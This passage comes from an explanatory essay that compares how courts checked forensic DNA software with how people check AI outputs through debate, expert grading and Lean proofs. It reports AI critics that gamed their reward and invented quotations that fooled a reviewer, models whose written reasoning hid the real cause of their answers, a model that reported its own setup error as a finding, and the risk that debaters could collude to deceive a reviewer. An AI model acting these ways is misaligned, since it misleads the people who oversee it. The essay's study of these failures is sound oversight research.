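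The critic earned a reward when the reviewer rejected the solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, against 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one. A developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at that point.

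Critics also learned bad habits. They won almost every time by writing long objections until the researchers imposed a word limit. Telling them to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect because the reward favoured objecting. When the researchers weakened the reviewer by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic routinely invented quotations, and the reviewer often believed them. Letting the first model reply helped in this case. Elasky and colleagues may have found replies useless because their critics had not been trained this way and seldom invented objections.

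Both training experiments used mathematics so that the researchers could count the errors. In a field with no answer key, the reviewer's approval would have risen in the same way and looked like progress.

### Whether the explanation is the real reason

A reviewer who follows every step of a model's explanation may still not know how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving the supposed answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now well out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

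STRmix's step-by-step output lists the numbers the program used, so Steven Myers could trace its faults in a spreadsheet. A language model's explanation, however, is more text from the same model, and correcting a step in it may not correct whatever produced the answer.

How much this matters depends on the task. A valid mathematical proof supports its conclusion regardless of how the model found it. But if a model recommends a supplier because of a hint in its instructions and then gives a sensible justification based on price, a reviewer who checks the prices will miss the real reason for the recommendation.

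### Debate and the courtroom

American courts also rely on an opponent to expose errors. Judges who admit TrueAllele or STRmix results expect the defence to find the weak points through cross-examination and its own experts. The experiments suggest that this works only if the opponent is skilled enough, can see the same material and is free to describe what it finds.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a critic no better than the reviewer at spotting errors didn't help. A judge is in a similar position when a defence expert says that software often has bugs but can't find one that matters, so Lemieux and Bove were right to ask for more than general doubt.

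Opponents in AI debates usually have equal access to the evidence. Both debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could read the story, whereas in *Anderson* the defence did not have Cybergenetics' source code. An experiment closer to *Anderson* would let only one debater read the story and penalise the other for finding no passage to quote.

A critic's freedom to describe errors is just as important. When Nathan Adams hinted at flaws in STRmix that court orders stopped him from describing, Lemieux gave the hints little weight. An AI reviewer should likewise give little weight to a debater's claim of an error if the debater doesn't identify it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Unlike a protective order, which protects the company, the word limit keeps the reviewer from being overwhelmed.

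*Hillary* was closer to a debate between equals, with Mark Perlin on one side and John Buckleton on the other. Catena did not need to follow the mathematics of either program to decide whether the state laboratory had tested STRmix on its own equipment. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will help a reviewer of AI outputs in the same way, by breaking a judgement that is too hard for the reviewer into smaller claims the reviewer can check. They tested debate only on programming problems and puzzles.

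Courts have some protections that a bare AI debate lacks. Witnesses can face punishment for lying, and the other side can check their quotations against the record. Kenton and colleagues' critic invented quotations because doing so won rewards. A tool like the one Khan and colleagues used to verify quotations would easily catch this. Opposing lawyers are also less likely than two copies of one model to overlook the same error. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the reviewer.

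However, an experimenter can make sure that a debate takes place, which a court case does not guarantee. Anderson and Ellis pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the arguments about TrueAllele.

### Work that experts can still grade

Reviewers don't always need this kind of help. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, asked models to do tasks from its own work and had its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

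*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the write-up alone might have believed this finding, but someone who runs such experiments would know to check the limit.

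In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A top benchmark score therefore didn't show that a model's work was good enough to use.

Epoch's staff could judge the work because they knew how to do it themselves. They had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Using AI models as graders instead would not be safe, since Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI reviewers tended to favour long answers and their own answers.

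## AI outputs that can be checked without following them

Epoch's staff could grade the models' work because they knew how to do it themselves. A reviewer can check some outputs without knowing how to produce them, because checking the answer is much easier than finding it. How much the reviewer must still take on trust depends on the kind of output.

### A factored number

RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is very hard. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software, and the job took ten days and used about 30 GPU-years of computing, equivalent to 30 graphics chips running for a year.

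*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors, which any laptop can multiply in an instant. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them, so nobody has to trust Claude or the factoring software. Even a system that was wrong 99 times out of 100 would be useful, because multiplication would expose every wrong answer. But multiplication shows only that the factors are correct, not how long the work took or how hard a longer number would be to factor. It also can't confirm Ivezic's argument, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), that 2,048-bit keys are still out of reach of ordinary computers.

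### A claim that testing can't settle

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true or false for the variables satisfies them all. Anyone can check a proposed solution by plugging it in, but finding one, or showing that none exists, seems much harder. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* possible choices. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

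To refute it, someone has to produce a method and prove that it is faster than that on all sufficiently large formulas. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in OpenAI's bound as roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring a constant, the number multiplying *n* is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and 0.02 when *n* is 2^1,000,000, and it eventually falls below any fixed *c*.

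Running the method would not reveal any of this. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The known-answer tests that judges relied on for TrueAllele would be useless here because the method would do an ordinary exhaustive search on every input small enough to test, so only a proof can support the claim.

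### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The process has four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean, along with definitions of any terms that Lean's libraries don't already contain.
2. A person or an AI model writes the proof, usually as short commands that tell Lean's other software to work out the details.
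3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof. Each step applies a rule of logic, a definition or a theorem that already has a proof.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and confirms that the result is exactly the statement from step 1. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

Suppose a step applies the theorem "every multiple of 4 is even" to the number 12. The kernel checks that the proof has already established that 12 is a multiple of 4, and that the conclusion is "12 is even". The author's reason for taking the step doesn't matter. Kleppmann (2025) therefore thinks, in *Prediction*, that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

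The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", a fault that can let a checker accept a false theorem. Running the proof through a second checker written by other people reduces that risk. A reviewer also needs to know whether the proof relies on unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

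Sometimes even running the check is hard. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores.

People soon had a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that they could read as well. By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook reported a still simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) had labelled that paper "Human understanding: some parts". A proof that people can follow lets them check the result without relying on Lean and understand why it is true.

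### Whether the statement means what its author intended

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required c to be both larger and smaller than a, no numbers would qualify, so it would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

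So someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Other statements take far longer to read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of Lean contain the definitions that give the final statement its meaning. Reading them would take 28 hours at the 200 lines an hour that Adams and Matthews cited for code, and probably longer because the definitions are so technical. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked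 the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the list's exceptional cases.

Xena reasonably argues that the strongest evidence for the statement is that the software proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that accidentally covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

Readers can also overestimate what a Lean file proves. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper says it proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

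Unchecked definitions become a bigger problem when other proofs build on them. Guu (2026) calls this "semantic debt" in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*. A library can keep passing the kernel's checks while its users lose track of which mathematical claims it supports. Similarly, courts admitted TrueAllele by citing *Foley* without re-examining the studies behind it.

### The Yang–Mills committee

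Five physicists and mathematicians had to judge a formal statement of this kind after OpenAI produced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof is meant to show that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. One of the five, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem that asks for such a proof.

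The committee relied on the computer to check that the formal proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal proof.

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theory could satisfy the theorem without being Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof checker would detect.

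The committee withheld the material while it worked, and other scientists objected. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then get the proof with an explanation of what it establishes. But it decided that a group like itself shouldn't set that policy, and released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

This is close to the best check a formal statement can get, and few AI outputs will have reviewers as well placed. The reviewers knew the subject, could see the material and, unlike the experts who read TrueAllele's code in *Ellis*, were free to publish their criticism. They could also draw on decades of agreement about what Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be.

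### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software can have formal proofs too, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic and its partner Theorem avoided the problem of writing specifications by reusing existing "fuzz tests". A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that no allowed input could cause a crash.

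EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs from 123 open-source libraries will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee assumes a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted every proof. Claude patched some libraries first and found no proof for some other programs.

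The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. This is a stronger result than proving that a program won't crash, because such a program can still give wrong answers.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. New York's FST had such a bug, which dropped loci without crashing the program, so FST could have passed a proof that it would never crash. New Jersey's Alcotest stored six readings in a space for four, which is the kind of memory error such a proof rules out.

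Another project proved more about a single program. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, a private messaging app. One property is that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a model of the processor, which people have to trust. That is much less to read, though still too much for a casual reviewer.

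Bugs can also come from the software around a verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean software that ran it. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over a decade of experience with verified cryptography, bugs kept appearing in the unverified code that connected it to other programs, while large verified parts stayed free of them. The lack of bugs in those parts is good evidence that verification works where people apply it.

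*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a program compiled for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V processors but harder to model. Like Anthropic's proof, it is about the compiled program, so no one has to trust the compiler. But compiling the same source code for another processor gives a different program, which needs its own proof.

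### Designs that a laboratory can test

Experiments can test some outputs that have no proof. Suppose an AI model designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, and one design in ten succeeds.

A laboratory can make each designed protein and measure whether it binds to the target without knowing why the model chose that design. A 10% success rate would make a DNA program useless, but it could be useful here because each design is tested separately. At that rate, if designs succeed independently, testing 20 gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one that binds.

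Checking a protein by experiment requires more trust than checking an answer by multiplication. A measurement can be wrong, and a protein that binds to its target may still be unsafe or ineffective as a medicine. Some designs are also dangerous to test, such as a bridge whose flaw might not show until it collapses.

### Whether a forensic program could be formally verified

A likelihood ratio in a live case has no such check. Multiplication can't confirm it, and no experiment can show who touched the gun. A formal proof could show that the code carries out the published method, but that is only part of the problem.

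Breath-test machines would be the easiest place to start with such proofs, because their arithmetic is short. But the result would depend on which specification the proof used. Washington's Alcotest truncated the mean, as its purchasing specification required, so a proof that it met that specification would have succeeded even though the machine did not follow the state's regulation.

DNA programs are harder to check, partly because they use a random walk. Suppose explanation A fits the peaks three times as well as explanation B. The program always accepts a move from B to A but accepts a move from A to B only one time in three. If it spends three quarters of its time at A, as it should, the moves in each direction balance, because 3/4 × 1/3 equals 1/4 × 1. Lean could check a general version of this argument and a proof that the code follows the acceptance rule.

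But the argument concerns the long run, so it doesn't show that a few hundred thousand steps are enough for a particular four-person mixture. The walk could still be stuck on the lower summit in Kaye's comparison. The program also rounds its numbers, so a proof about exact fractions wouldn't automatically apply to it.

The table assumes that someone had tried to prove that each program followed its published method.

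| Fault | Would the attempt have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| The Alcotest storing six readings in a space for four | Yes |
| STRmix counting the suspect's alleles twice | Yes |
| FST dropping loci | Yes, if the specification came from the laboratory's published article |
| STRmix reusing one starting number after midnight | Only if the specification required repeated runs to differ |
| A random walk that stops too early | Probably not |
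| A drop-out rate that is wrong for the sample | No |
| A brother treated as an unrelated stranger | No |
| An altered DNA file | No |

A proof might also ease the dispute over trade secrets. The specification could be public while the code stayed private, and a court could have the proof checked on a secure computer without anyone reading the code. If the proof covered the compiled program, the court could also confirm that the laboratory had used the same copy, which the experts in *Ellis* couldn't establish. The proof would also address McConnell's worry that TrueAllele's published algorithm doesn't show whether the code follows it.

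Writing the specification would probably be the hardest part. STRmix had no requirements document until Nathan Adams complained. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI has made proofs easier to produce and moved the difficulty to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Yang–Mills committee's experience supports their argument.

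A developer could reasonably reply that the money would do more good if spent on testing more five-person mixtures. Those tests might reveal larger problems than STRmix's known coding faults, which mostly changed ratios only slightly. A proof would help most with the errors that worried Caneiro's lawyers, which give a true contributor a plausible but wrong ratio.

Lawyers would also have to describe the proof accurately. In one software project, the Ethereum Foundation found that a claim of verified "correctness" covered only a narrower property of certain processor instructions. A jury told that STRmix had been "proved correct" might easily think the proof covered the DNA on the gun.
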